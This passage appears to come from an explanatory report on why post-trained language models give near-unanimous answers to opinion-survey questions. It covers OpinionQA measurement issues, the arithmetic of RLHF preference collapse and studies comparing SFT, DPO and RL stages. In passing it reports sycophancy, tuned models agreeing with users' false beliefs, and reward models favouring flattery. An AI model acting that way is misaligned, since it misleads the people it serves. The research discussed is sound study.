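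Another artefact could make a model with concentrated answers look liberal only because liberals are more united. Suppose 90% of liberals and 60% of conservatives support some policy. A model that always supports it has an alignment of 0.90 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives, although it gives the most common answer in both groups. The sharpening test removes this problem by making every group unanimous, so this model would match both groups perfectly. Since text-davinci-003 converged on the sharpened views of liberals and moderates in particular, the unity of liberals cannot explain all of its lean.

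### One letter or a written reply

Santurkar and colleagues used the probabilities the models gave to each answer letter, not written answers. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that this became the usual method because base models follow instructions so poorly that their written replies are hard to interpret, a problem that ranking the listed options avoids. Tuned models can write clear answers, but these do not always match the letter probabilities. In the paper's tests of Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model, the written answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, were generally more accurate than the first-letter method suggested.

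In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of mismatch with OpinionQA's own questions. This can happen when a model replies "My answer is C", because the first token is "My". A researcher who looks for a letter there is comparing small probabilities, and the most probable letter may not be C.

The objection is weaker for text-davinci-003 than for the chat models that followed. Santurkar and colleagues found that the tuned models put an especially high share of their probability on the answer letters, so text-davinci-003 would probably have answered with a letter. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues questioned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they had to add an instruction to respond with a single letter. Without it, on most questions, none of the five most likely first tokens was an answer letter.

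That instruction makes the model choose, which raises a separate problem that Röttger and colleagues (2024) examine in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* They use the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire with 62 statements. Respondents can agree or disagree, strongly or not, but cannot give a neutral answer. They chose the test partly because researchers typically use multiple-choice formats to measure models' values, and they name OpinionQA as another example.

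OpinionQA let models refuse to answer, but text-davinci-003 gave that option only 2% of its probability. Developers encourage such models to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but Santurkar and colleagues note that the models rarely did so when given a list of options. In conversation, the same model might have described both sides. The researchers cite two earlier studies that found a liberal lean in other settings, but they leave open how far their own result applies beyond multiple-choice questions. In a September 2023 policy brief, they repeat that multiple-choice answers may not match what users see in open conversation. The 99% figure therefore describes a forced choice between approval and disapproval, not how often the model would have praised Biden to someone who asked about him.

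### Different questions, different leans

A model's measured lean also depends on the mix of topics. Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 broad topics and, for traits such as ideology, income and religion, found the group that each model matched best on each topic. They then calculated how often that group was also the model's best match overall, averaging across the traits. The average was 0.575 for text-davinci-003 and 0.405 for text-davinci-001, so the best-matching group differed from the overall best match on more than two-fifths of topics for the first model and well over half for the second.

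Religion is the clearest exception to the liberal pattern, as both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives on that topic. A questionnaire with many questions about religion would show a smaller liberal lean in these models than one about other subjects, and might show none. Comparing a lean measured on OpinionQA with one from the Political Compass Test, which has 14 statements on the economy and 5 on religion, is therefore risky.

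OpinionQA's questions are all in English and its respondents all live in the United States, so Santurkar and colleagues limit their conclusions to that country. Their results cannot show whether text-davinci-003 would have given the same answers in Spanish, even to the same questions about American politics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried about 2,300 questions from international surveys. The models they tested again gave answers closer to uniform than to those of any country's respondents, so the problem of near-random answers extends beyond American polls.

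The choice of question can change the measured opinion of even a single politician, and this is true of people too. The July 2021 survey that found 55% approval of Biden also asked respondents to rate him on a feeling thermometer, from 0 for cold to 100 for warm. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 91 June 2021 Final Topline* (2021), which includes the July results, gives an average of 48. He received ratings above 50 from 43% of respondents, including 28% who rated him over 75, and ratings below 50 from 42%, including 33% who rated him under 25. The same respondents were almost evenly split on whether they felt warm or cold towards Biden, although approval exceeded disapproval by 12 points.

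## Why would training on human preferences turn a majority into near-unanimity?

In the 2023 study, the only model known to have been trained with RLHF was also the only one whose answers converged on the most common views. One model is not enough evidence to conclude that RLHF was responsible, but there is a mathematical reason to expect such a result from RLHF. Even if annotators split 55% to 45% and the reward model learns that split exactly, the standard training objective can lead a language model to give the majority's answer more than 99% of the time.

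### From a vote to a reward

Developers have to turn annotators' choices between replies into scores. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It gives each reply $y$ a reward $r(y)$, and assumes that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

Suppose annotators compare a reply that approves of a politician with one that disapproves, and each picks the reply that matches their own view. Only the gap between the two replies' rewards matters, and it equals the natural logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks approval. If 55% pick approval, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. An even vote gives a gap of zero, and a 90% majority gives a gap of about 2.2.

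This step preserves the size of the majority, since anyone can convert 0.20 back into 55%, but it loses the nature of the disagreement. The same 55% could come from annotators who are all nearly indifferent or from two camps with firm, opposite views. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) points out that infinitely many mixtures of individual preferences can produce the same percentages. If a dataset omits who made each choice, nobody can recover the camps from it.

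### What the objective does with a small gap

The simplest goal for the next step would be to maximise the average reward of the model's replies. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that if 51% of annotators preferred one reply and 49% the other, a model trained with this goal would give the majority's reply every time. The average reward is highest when the model always gives the reply with the higher reward, however small the difference.

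The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model counteracts this. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the opinion distribution of the model in training and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the distribution it started with. The starting model has often already had supervised fine-tuning, but the examples below call it the base model for simplicity. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker pull back towards $\pi_{\text{base}}$. The coefficient of the penalty is $1/\beta$ here, but some papers, including that of Xiao and colleagues, call this coefficient $\beta$.

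At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that $r(y) - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}$ must be the same for every answer, which gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{base}}(y')\,e^{\beta r(y')}}$$

Each answer's starting probability is multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, and the results are rescaled to add up to one. With two answers and a 55% majority for approval, this multiplies the starting odds of approval by $(0.55/0.45)^\beta$. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this kind of training as a form of Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior. Under that interpretation, a $\beta$ of 20 counts one 55/45 vote as twenty independent votes with the same result.

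The table shows the resulting probability of approval for three base models, all trained on the same 55/45 vote.

| β | Penalty coefficient (1/β) | Base approves 55% | Base approves 50% | Base approves 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 59.9% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 76.9% | 73.2% | 69.1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 90.1% | 88.1% | 85.9% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 98.5% | 98.2% | 97.8% |
| 25 | 0.04 | 99.5% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

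With a $\beta$ of 1, the evenly split base model ends up at exactly 55%, so a divided vote does not by itself produce a one-sided model. The near-unanimity comes from the objective and its settings. If the base model already approves 55% of the time, even a $\beta$ of 1 pushes it past 55%, because training adds the annotators' majority to the existing one. In the bottom row, the starting point hardly matters. DPO has the same optimum, so the arithmetic applies to it as well.

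The formula also explains why the sharpening test suits this kind of caricature. If the base model and the annotators have the same opinion distribution, and the rewards reflect it exactly, the optimum is that distribution raised to the power $1+\beta$ and rescaled. This is equivalent to applying a sampling temperature of $T = 1/(1+\beta)$, the method Santurkar and colleagues used to sharpen human opinion. For the earlier invented group, a $\beta$ of 9 would raise "strongly approve" from 45% to about 92%, just as a temperature of 0.1 did.

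### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where a model virtually disregards minority preferences. They stress a cause that the table leaves out, a base model that is already one-sided. If the base model approves 99% of the time and 55% of annotators approve, training with a $\beta$ of 1 raises the model's approval rate to 99.2%. If 55% of annotators disapprove instead, the trained model still approves 98.8% of the time, contradicting the majority it was supposed to learn from.

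When they generated two replies to the same prompt with Llama 2 7B or OPT-1.3B, the starting model usually gave one reply almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect that length is part of the reason. A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a longer reply is usually far less likely than a shorter one. Length matters less for a poll question that a model answers with one letter.

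Their alternative, preference matching, trains the model to give each reply with probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so a 55/45 vote produces a 55/45 model. They found that the penalty needed for this must be the logarithm of the reply's own probability, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. The objective then becomes the average reward plus the entropy of the model's replies. This is equivalent to using a uniform base model and a $\beta$ of 1, the one case in the table that reproduced the annotators' split.

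A uniform distribution over two letters is harmless, but a uniform distribution over every possible string of tokens puts almost all its probability on nonsense. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, the model failed to produce natural text. They fixed this by restricting the method to replies to which the starting model gave a reasonably high probability. The restricted version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% to 41% compared with standard RLHF. The method is one of several attempts to preserve a spread of answers by changing the training objective. But even perfect matching would reproduce only the preferences of the annotators, who may not resemble the public.

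### Is collapse built into the objective?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings of this objective make a concentrated distribution the correct solution. This is because rewards enter the formula as exponents, so small differences in reward become large differences in probability. A better training algorithm would then only bring the model closer to that concentrated distribution. The paper's example of a setting that leaves effectively one solution is a penalty coefficient of 0.001, which is a $\beta$ of 1,000. At that value, a vote of 50.25% to 49.75% would move an evenly divided base model to more than 99.99% probability on the majority's answer.

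They also show that two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had in the base model, whatever the value of $\beta$. They regard this as a drawback, because good but unusual solutions to a problem stay unusual. It is more welcome for a question about a politician, because training with a reward model that scored approval and disapproval equally would preserve a base model's 55/45 split. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks doesn't directly change that split either, because no test marks approval of a politician as correct, but training on other tasks can still change how a model answers the question.

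*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to prove an apparently opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that was possible in the base model keeps a probability above zero. Both conclusions are true, under different definitions of collapse. In the bottom row of the table, the model that began at 55% still disapproves about 0.5% of the time, but a researcher who asked it 100 times would more likely than not see no disapproval. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) more usefully describes the penalty as opposing, but not removing, the pressure to collapse, which comes from maximising expected reward.

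The majority view doesn't always win, because a real model can express each side in many different replies, some of which will score better for reasons unrelated to politics. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that as $\beta$ grows, a few replies with extremely high rewards can outweigh the average. They were studying a different problem, the tendency of tuned models to agree with users' false beliefs. But by the same reasoning, a handful of very well-written criticisms could pull a model towards disapproval of a politician even if annotators usually preferred approval.

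In their analysis, the size of the shift depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the base model's probability of giving one kind of answer. This product is largest at 50% and close to zero when the base model is nearly certain, so a small reward gap moves a model most on the questions where its answers were most evenly split. For a small $\beta$, the shift is roughly $\beta$ times $p(1-p)$ times the reward gap. In the 55/45 example with a $\beta$ of 1, that comes to about 5 percentage points, which agrees with the table.

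### How far real training follows the arithmetic

The worked example assumes that the reward model learns a gap of exactly 0.20, but real reward models are less accurate. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested them on pairs of replies that isolated stylistic features such as flattery and length.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), the models' preferences on these pairs conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. A reward model with errors of that kind could misjudge which view has a narrow majority, as well as the size of that majority.

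A reward model can also learn a gap that is far too small. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained reward models on 219 to 254 pairs of answers to everyday questions about cultural values. When 55% of the labels favoured one side, the median gap was at most about 0.01. With 75% it was 0.03 to 0.26, although the Bradley–Terry model implies 1.10. Since the optimum depends only on $\beta$ multiplied by the gap, a gap of 0.01 with a $\beta$ of 400 has the same effect as a gap of 0.20 with a $\beta$ of 20. Readers can therefore infer little about how much collapse to expect from a developer's published $\beta$ unless they also know the scale of the rewards.

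Training may also stop well short of the optimum. When Xiao and colleagues cut the penalty coefficient for Llama 2 7B from 1 to 0.1, the entropy of its output under standard RLHF fell, as the theory predicts, but only from 1.05 to 0.92.

### Single answers and typical text

Supervised fine-tuning can produce unanimity without any vote. If the data contain only one answer to a prompt, the model scores best by giving that answer a probability of 100%. A dataset that repeated the approval question with 55 approving answers and 45 disapproving ones would push the model towards 55/45, as base training does. But developers choose example answers for their quality, and have little reason to include the same question with conflicting answers.

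The range of sources matters as well. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared two versions of Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning. Averaged over 15 tasks, the version trained on reasoning traces from two other models lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning, while the version trained further on broader data lost 38%. The method was the same, so differences in the data are a likely reason for the gap, although the second version also started from the first.

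Another possible cause is typicality bias, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verbalized Sampling* as people's tendency to favour familiar, predictable text. They took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, in which both replies to a prompt had the same rating for correctness. Replies to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get higher ratings for helpfulness. The estimated weight of this effect, $\alpha$, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

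If the reward includes $\alpha \ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1+\alpha\beta}\, e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(y)}$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the part of the reward that reflects the reply's actual merits. Suppose annotators have no preference at all between approving and disapproving replies, and the base model approves 55% of the time. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57, approval would rise to 79% at a $\beta$ of 10 and 92% at 20. These figures are only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from helpfulness ratings of whole replies, not from votes on one-word answers.

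Typicality bias amplifies whichever view is most probable under the base model, regardless of what the annotators think of the politician. Zhang and colleagues conclude that preference data can cause collapse even with a perfect reward model. This qualifies the earlier result that a divided vote is harmless in itself, but the size of the effect still depends heavily on the settings. At a $\beta$ of 1, the same bias would raise approval only from 55% to about 58%.

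### Who the annotators are

The annotators' politics affects both which opinion the model collapses to and how much pressure the collapse takes. In the July 2021 poll, 92% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans approved of Joe Biden. If a company's annotators were 70% Democrats and 30% Republicans and approved at those rates, 69.5% of them would approve overall, and the reward gap would be 0.82 instead of 0.20. A base model at 55% approval would then reach 99% at a $\beta$ of about 5, compared with about 22 if the annotators matched the public.

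If 40% of the raters were Democrats and 60% Republicans, only 47% would approve of Biden. At a $\beta$ of 25, the same base model would fall to about 6% approval. A fairly small change in which raters are hired would therefore move the model from near-unanimous approval of Biden to near-unanimous disapproval. The make-up of the InstructGPT raters could have produced a liberal lean in the same way.

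Even a known group of annotators may not have a stable majority. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often produce judgements on the spot without holding a real opinion. In two RLHF datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement about harm on 18.6% of prompts. Under strong training pressure, such a reversal would switch a model from near-unanimity on one side to near-unanimity on the other.

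Developers can also make replies more uniform by instructing annotators or models not to take sides on politicians. But those replies would be neutral, so such instructions can't explain near-unanimous approval.

### From ordinary requests to politicians

The largest gap in the argument is that annotators have probably judged very few pairs in which one reply approves of a named politician and the other disapproves. People mostly ask chatbots for other things, and preference data mostly reflect that. For some models, such as Olmo 3, many of the preference pairs involved no human vote. If annotators rarely judged approval of politicians, the collapse on approval questions must come from training on other material, and the formula for the optimum does not describe how that happens.

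Some evidence suggests that this can happen. Dierking and colleagues found that training a model towards one side of a cultural value also shifted its answers on topics left out of the training. Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 line trained on reasoning traces lost 78% of its variety on PRISM, a set of conversations that includes contested topics. However, their measure compares the meaning of whole replies, and by another measure the replies still tended to contradict one another, so the wording had converged more clearly than the opinions.

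Tuned models may lose the spread of views for reasons unrelated to politics. Jang and colleagues attribute these models' failure to answer in requested proportions to instruction training, not to social biases acquired in alignment. More than 94% of calls gave the same option even when the prompt requested an even split. A model that can't vary its answers on request would also give one answer about a politician, and a slight tilt in the base model or the reward might determine which.

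These explanations predict different patterns. If a model picks up annotators' political views, it should approve of the politicians they support and disapprove of their opponents. If annotators simply prefer polite and positive replies, it might approve of politicians from both parties. If the model is generally unable to vary its answers, they should be just as uniform on questions with no political content. The pattern may also differ between models, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, give more varied output than the human data they are supposed to match.

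## Which stage of training narrows the answers?

Both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning can narrow a model's answers. Researchers who tested the same models at each stage mostly found that supervised fine-tuning, which involves no votes or rewards, had narrowed the answers a great deal before preference tuning began. Preference tuning then narrowed them further in some models and hardly at all in others.

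Earlier comparisons could not separate the effects of each training stage. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared several base models with tuned versions on international survey questions and a personality questionnaire. They measured how far the models' answers were from people's using Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as the overlap shrinks. On the survey questions, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Google's Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B. The distance was greater for the tuned version in every comparison except GPT-3 on the personality questionnaire, and the researchers could not confirm that the two OpenAI models they compared were a base model and its tuned version. They tested models only from the start and end of post-training, so the increase could have come from any stage in between.

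Some developers now release intermediate versions of their models, and three studies from 2026 tested them. Jang and colleagues measured how far a model's answers were from a distribution it was prompted to follow. Ziaei measured how much answers varied among simulated survey respondents, and Karouzos and colleagues measured how much a model's replies to the same prompt differed in meaning.

| Model and measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
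|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B: distance from the requested distribution (0 is exact) | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.1 70B to Tülu 3 70B: dispersion retention (1 is the human spread) | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think: variety of meaning kept | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct: variety of meaning kept | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

### Answering in requested proportions

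Jang and colleagues gave each model five target distributions, including a fair coin, a 70/30 split and an even spread over five numbers. Each prompt described one target and asked for a single draw from it. They repeated every prompt 200 times at a temperature of 1, measured the total variation distance between the answers and each target, and averaged the five distances.

In OLMo 2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, this distance rose by 0.085 with SFT, 0.090 with DPO and 0.031 with reinforcement learning. Nearly 60% of the increase therefore came after SFT, which makes this the clearest evidence that preference tuning adds to the problem. However, the researchers point out that each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so the figures show at which stages the distance grows, not what DPO alone would have done to the base model.

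Their other results show that a model can lose its spread without any preference tuning. The developers of Mistral 7B v0.3 describe its tuning as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, yet the model's average distance rose from 0.20 to 0.45. The increase for Llama 3.1 8B, whose tuning included RLHF, was smaller, from 0.19 to 0.34. Tuning improved Llama's answers to the 70/30 prompt, reducing the distance from 0.15 to 0.02. On the fair coin, the distance rose from 0.05 to 0.41, so one side came up about 91% of the time.

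More training of any kind might have the same effect, so the researchers also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions more tokens that were not instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version of the same base model scored 0.540.

The prompts may also have contributed to the difference, because the base models saw a few worked examples while the tuned models received the request in their usual chat format. To test this, the researchers kept the prompt the same, calculated how tuning had changed each of a model's weights, and added different proportions of that change to the base model. For Qwen2.5, the distance was 0.198 with none of the change, 0.291 with half, 0.459 with all of it and 0.519 with 125%. The same procedure on OLMo 2's supervised stage alone gave 0.236, 0.254, 0.317 and 0.410.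 The changed weights clearly matter, although the chat format probably explains some of the higher figure of 0.540 for Qwen.

In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) studied how supervised fine-tuning affects fiction. They had models write stories and measured the entropy of features such as genre and location. When they fine-tuned models on more instruction examples, the stories became less varied. The models that fitted the examples most closely also tended to write the least varied stories. This would be expected if a model learns the narrow range of its examples along with their quality. However, a model could write very similar stories and still give varied political answers.

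### Simulated respondents from twelve countries

Ziaei's test is closer to an opinion poll. Each prompt described a real respondent to the World Values Survey in about 60 words, covering age, country, religion and general values, and told the model to answer as that person. The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs. Its six questions included whether men make better political leaders than women and how much confidence the person had in the government. The model ran at temperature zero, so all the variation in its answers came from differences between the simulated people.

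Supervised fine-tuning cut the dispersion retention of Llama 3.1 70B from 1.22 to 0.59, while accuracy rose by only 0.9 percentage points. DPO raised retention slightly, to 0.64. The confidence intervals for the two tuned versions overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that DPO restores any spread, but DPO showed no sign of removing more.

Some narrowing is reasonable in this kind of test. A short description isn't enough to tell what a person thinks, so a model that makes the best single guess for each person will give less varied answers than the people did. Ziaei estimates that an ideal guesser would retain about 0.31 of the human spread on average, well below the 0.59 that remained after SFT. But if SFT had only made the model a better guesser, its accuracy should have risen more, and the distribution of its answers should not have moved further from the human one. The average Wasserstein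 distance between the two distributions rose from 0.52 to 0.71.

SFT also created a gap between countries. The base model's retention was nearly the same for the five Western countries in the test (1.21) as for the other seven (1.22). After SFT, it was 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others. DPO and reinforcement learning left the gap roughly unchanged. Most other tuned models in the study showed a similar gap, but it was very small in Qwen 3.5 9B, so tuning does not inevitably produce it.

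Ziaei then trained the models on the survey itself. Tülu 3 went through another round of DPO on 100,000 pairs, each containing a respondent's real answer, marked as preferred, and a different answer that someone else had given. Accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, the highest in the study, but retention fell from 0.64 to 0.50. Retention was between 0.70 and 0.87 in the Western countries, but only 0.16 in Ethiopia and 0.11 in Nigeria. The ideal guesser would have kept 0.31 of the spread among Nigerians, so the model dropped differences that the descriptions supported. Asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 people, although the Kenyan respondents averaged 3.44 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

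The experiments with Qwen 3.5 9B allow a more direct comparison of training methods because they all drew on the same survey respondents. Retention fell from 0.73 to 0.68 with SFT and to 0.62 with DPO. DPO therefore narrowed the answers more, even though it made only one pass through the data and SFT made three, but the uncertainty intervals for the two changes overlap. The small drop with SFT is plausible because its examples came from thousands of people who disagreed with one another, whereas ordinary instruction data may contain just one answer to a question.

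Reinforcement learning made little difference when it rewarded the model for matching an individual's answer. Retention fell to 0.21 when Ziaei instead rewarded each answer according to how common it was among people in the same country. Under this scheme, a model gets the highest average reward by always giving the most common answer. Maximising average reward in RLHF favours the majority for the same reason.

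Raising the temperature did not restore the spread of answers. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, only 3.7% of the survey-trained Tülu model's answers changed, and its retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For the Qwen model trained with DPO, 7.1% of answers changed and retention rose from 0.62 to 0.65, but the distribution came no closer to the human one. Because a temperature of 1 leaves a model's probabilities unaltered, the Tülu model must have put nearly all its probability on one answer for most of the people it simulated. Ziaei did not repeat this test on the earlier Tülu versions, so we don't know how this concentration changed from SFT to DPO.

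Other remedies had mixed results. Taking about 5% of the answers from the original Qwen model instead of the survey-trained Tülu raised retention from 0.51 to 0.62 on a held-out part of the test, and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. Asking GPT-4o to answer as a randomly chosen person who fitted the description raised its retention only from 0.61 to 0.68. When GPT-4o wrote out a distribution of answers for each person and the program drew one from it, retention overshot to 1.34 and accuracy fell by 12 points.

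### The training examples matter as well

The two Olmo 3 lines in the table, Think and Instruct, both went through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning, but on different data. Think learned from reasoning traces, while Instruct was trained further on broader data. Karouzos and colleagues compared 16 replies to each prompt and found that DPO reduced variety by only a further 4 percentage points in Think, but by 23 in Instruct.

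DPO therefore had a large effect in one line and a small one in the Think line. According to the researchers, DPO had little variety left to remove from the Think version, in which the preferred and rejected replies were probably already alike. The preference data also differed between the two lines, so the state of the model after SFT may not fully explain the difference. Broader SFT data delayed the loss of variety but did not prevent it, and the two lines ended up with similar shares of the base model's variety, 38% and 34%.

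In six other versions of Olmo 3, the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model. These versions kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, so reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not have to narrow a model's replies. But they also improved much less, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the final Think model. Their variety may have survived partly because training changed them less.

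Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think model converged on one answer because it wrote out its reasoning. When they made it skip the reasoning, its replies became less accurate on many tasks but generally no more varied.

Losing variety can be an improvement when the lost replies were wrong. On one set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained when the researchers looked only at correct solutions. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% remained. Approval of a politician has no correct answer, so removing mistakes can't justify a loss of disagreement there.

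On the PRISM conversations, the final Instruct model's replies no longer tended to contradict one another, unlike the Think model's. This suggests that its replies had converged in position as well as wording. The researchers caution that they cannot tell from their measures which perspectives disappeared.

### Training a model towards one side

Ordinary post-training changes many things at once. Dierking and colleagues isolated one of them by training models to favour one side of a disagreement over values. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it open. The questions covered six cultural values, and the researchers trained separate copies of each model towards each side of every value. They then looked for three effects:

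- Default collapse: the model favours the trained side when the prompt does not say which view to take.
- Steerability loss: the model no longer gives the other side's answer when told to.
- Recognition failure: the model cannot tell which of the two answers expresses a given view.

Supervised fine-tuning raised the share of questions on which Llama 3.1 favoured the trained side from 50% to 100%. The starting figure is guaranteed to be 50% because the results for opposite sides are averaged. The share of questions on which the model could take either side when instructed fell from 88% to 0.9%, and the share on which it recognised both sides' answers fell from 76% to 11%. The changes were just as strong on topics that were not in the training data.

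A model that doesn't give the opposing answer might be refusing or might not know which answer that is. In most cases where steering failed, the model had also failed to recognise the opposing answer, which suggests it didn't know. The researchers then trained the collapsed models only to match answers with views. Steerability returned to 95%, but the models still favoured the originally trained side on 90% of questions. A one-sided default and an inability to speak for the other side are therefore separate problems, and a developer could fix one without fixing the other.

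The loss was also less severe when the models wrote their own answers, and they could still argue for a side whose answer they almost never picked from a list. A judge model rated the written answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full agreement with the requested view and 4 meant a balanced answer. When the prompt asked for the view opposed in training, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12.

All three training methods produced default collapse when the training signal favoured one side. GPT-4.1 mini, the only model trained with DPO, collapsed almost completely at every penalty setting. With RLHF, Llama 3.1 favoured the trained side on 52% of questions at a $\beta$ of 5, 69% at 20 and 92% at 1,000. With SFT, the rate reached nearly 100% within a small fraction of the first pass through the training examples.

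The researchers also used RLHF to test what happens when annotators disagree. At a $\beta$ of 1,000, the model favoured the majority's side on 93% of questions after training on a 75/25 split, about the same as with unanimous labels, but on only 70% after training on a 55/45 split. A simple reward calculation predicts that a narrow majority would have a stronger effect with optimisation this strong, but these reward models had learned only tiny gaps in reward from the 55/45 labels.

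These percentages count the questions on which the trained side's answer was the more probable of the two. A model that gave that answer a 51% probability on every question would score 100%, as would one that gave it 99%. The measure therefore shows how consistently a model leans towards one side, but not whether it still spreads its probability across both answers on a particular question. The RLHF results are also less reliable than the SFT results, because in many RLHF runs the two answer letters together received less than half of the model's probability.

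Dierking and colleagues repeated the SFT experiment with 719 political questions from Pew surveys. They chose questions on which more than 65% of very liberal Democrats took one side and more than 65% of very conservative Republicans took the other. Before this training, the model took the liberal group's side on 82% of the held-out questions.

The 82% figure shows a strong lean, but not where the lean came from. The researchers call any model they started with a "base model", and one of these, GPT-4.1 mini, was a finished commercial product. The lean could therefore come from the original training text, earlier post-training or both. The figure also doesn't establish a caricature, because the liberal answer only had to be the more probable one.

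After training towards either the liberal or the conservative group, the model took that group's side on 93% of questions, averaged over the two groups. The model trained towards the conservative group must therefore have reached at least 86%, up from 18%, even if the other reached 100%. Examples based on only 345 questions were enough to reverse the lean. Steerability fell from 46% to 31% while recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so the close link between them on the cultural questions did not hold for politics.

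### Why the results for DPO differ

Jang and colleagues found that DPO made OLMo 2 worse at following a requested distribution, while Ziaei found that it left the spread of Tülu 3's simulated respondents almost unchanged. These findings are compatible because the tests measure different kinds of spread. Jang and colleagues sampled many answers to one prompt, while Ziaei took the most likely answer to each of many different prompts.

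Suppose a model after SFT approves of a politician 70% of the time when it answers as a Democrat and 30% of the time when it answers as a Republican, and DPO then moves these figures to 99% and 1%. At temperature zero, both versions approve for every simulated Democrat and disapprove for every simulated Republican, so dispersion retention is the same. Sampling many answers from the same simulated Democrat would reveal the change. DPO could have changed Tülu 3 in this way without the main test detecting it.

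The tasks also differ. A model told to answer "A" 70% of the time may fail because it treats the instruction as a request for the best answer, and that failure would be weak evidence about its political opinions. Simulating a respondent depends on how the model associates people's circumstances with their views. DPO could strengthen or weaken those associations without changing how well the model follows a stated percentage.

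The Olmo 3 results also suggest that DPO's effect depends on how much variety remains after SFT. That could explain why Tülu 3 changed so little after losing much of its variety during SFT. OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 also differ in size and base model, and none of these studies ran both tests on both models.

Neither measure quite fits an ordinary user's question about a politician. Repeated sampling is the appropriate method, but the evidence from it concerns coins and numbers. The survey evidence does concern real attitudes, though it comes from models answering as described people and choosing from fixed answers. Together, the two kinds of evidence are enough to reject the idea that preference tuning is the only cause of the narrowing, but they don't establish how much of the narrowing on political approval comes from each stage.

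None of the experiments included a question about a named politician. The closest items were policy questions from Pew and the World Values Survey question about confidence in the government, on which the answers of both GPT-4o and the survey-trained Tülu had about half the spread of human answers. Training may affect answers about a particular politician differently. For instance, SFT examples that teach a model to avoid taking sides could lead it to give a neutral reply instead of expressing approval or disapproval.

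A direct test would ask every released stage of a model such as Olmo 3 the same approval question and sample many answers from each.

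## What do current models say about named politicians?

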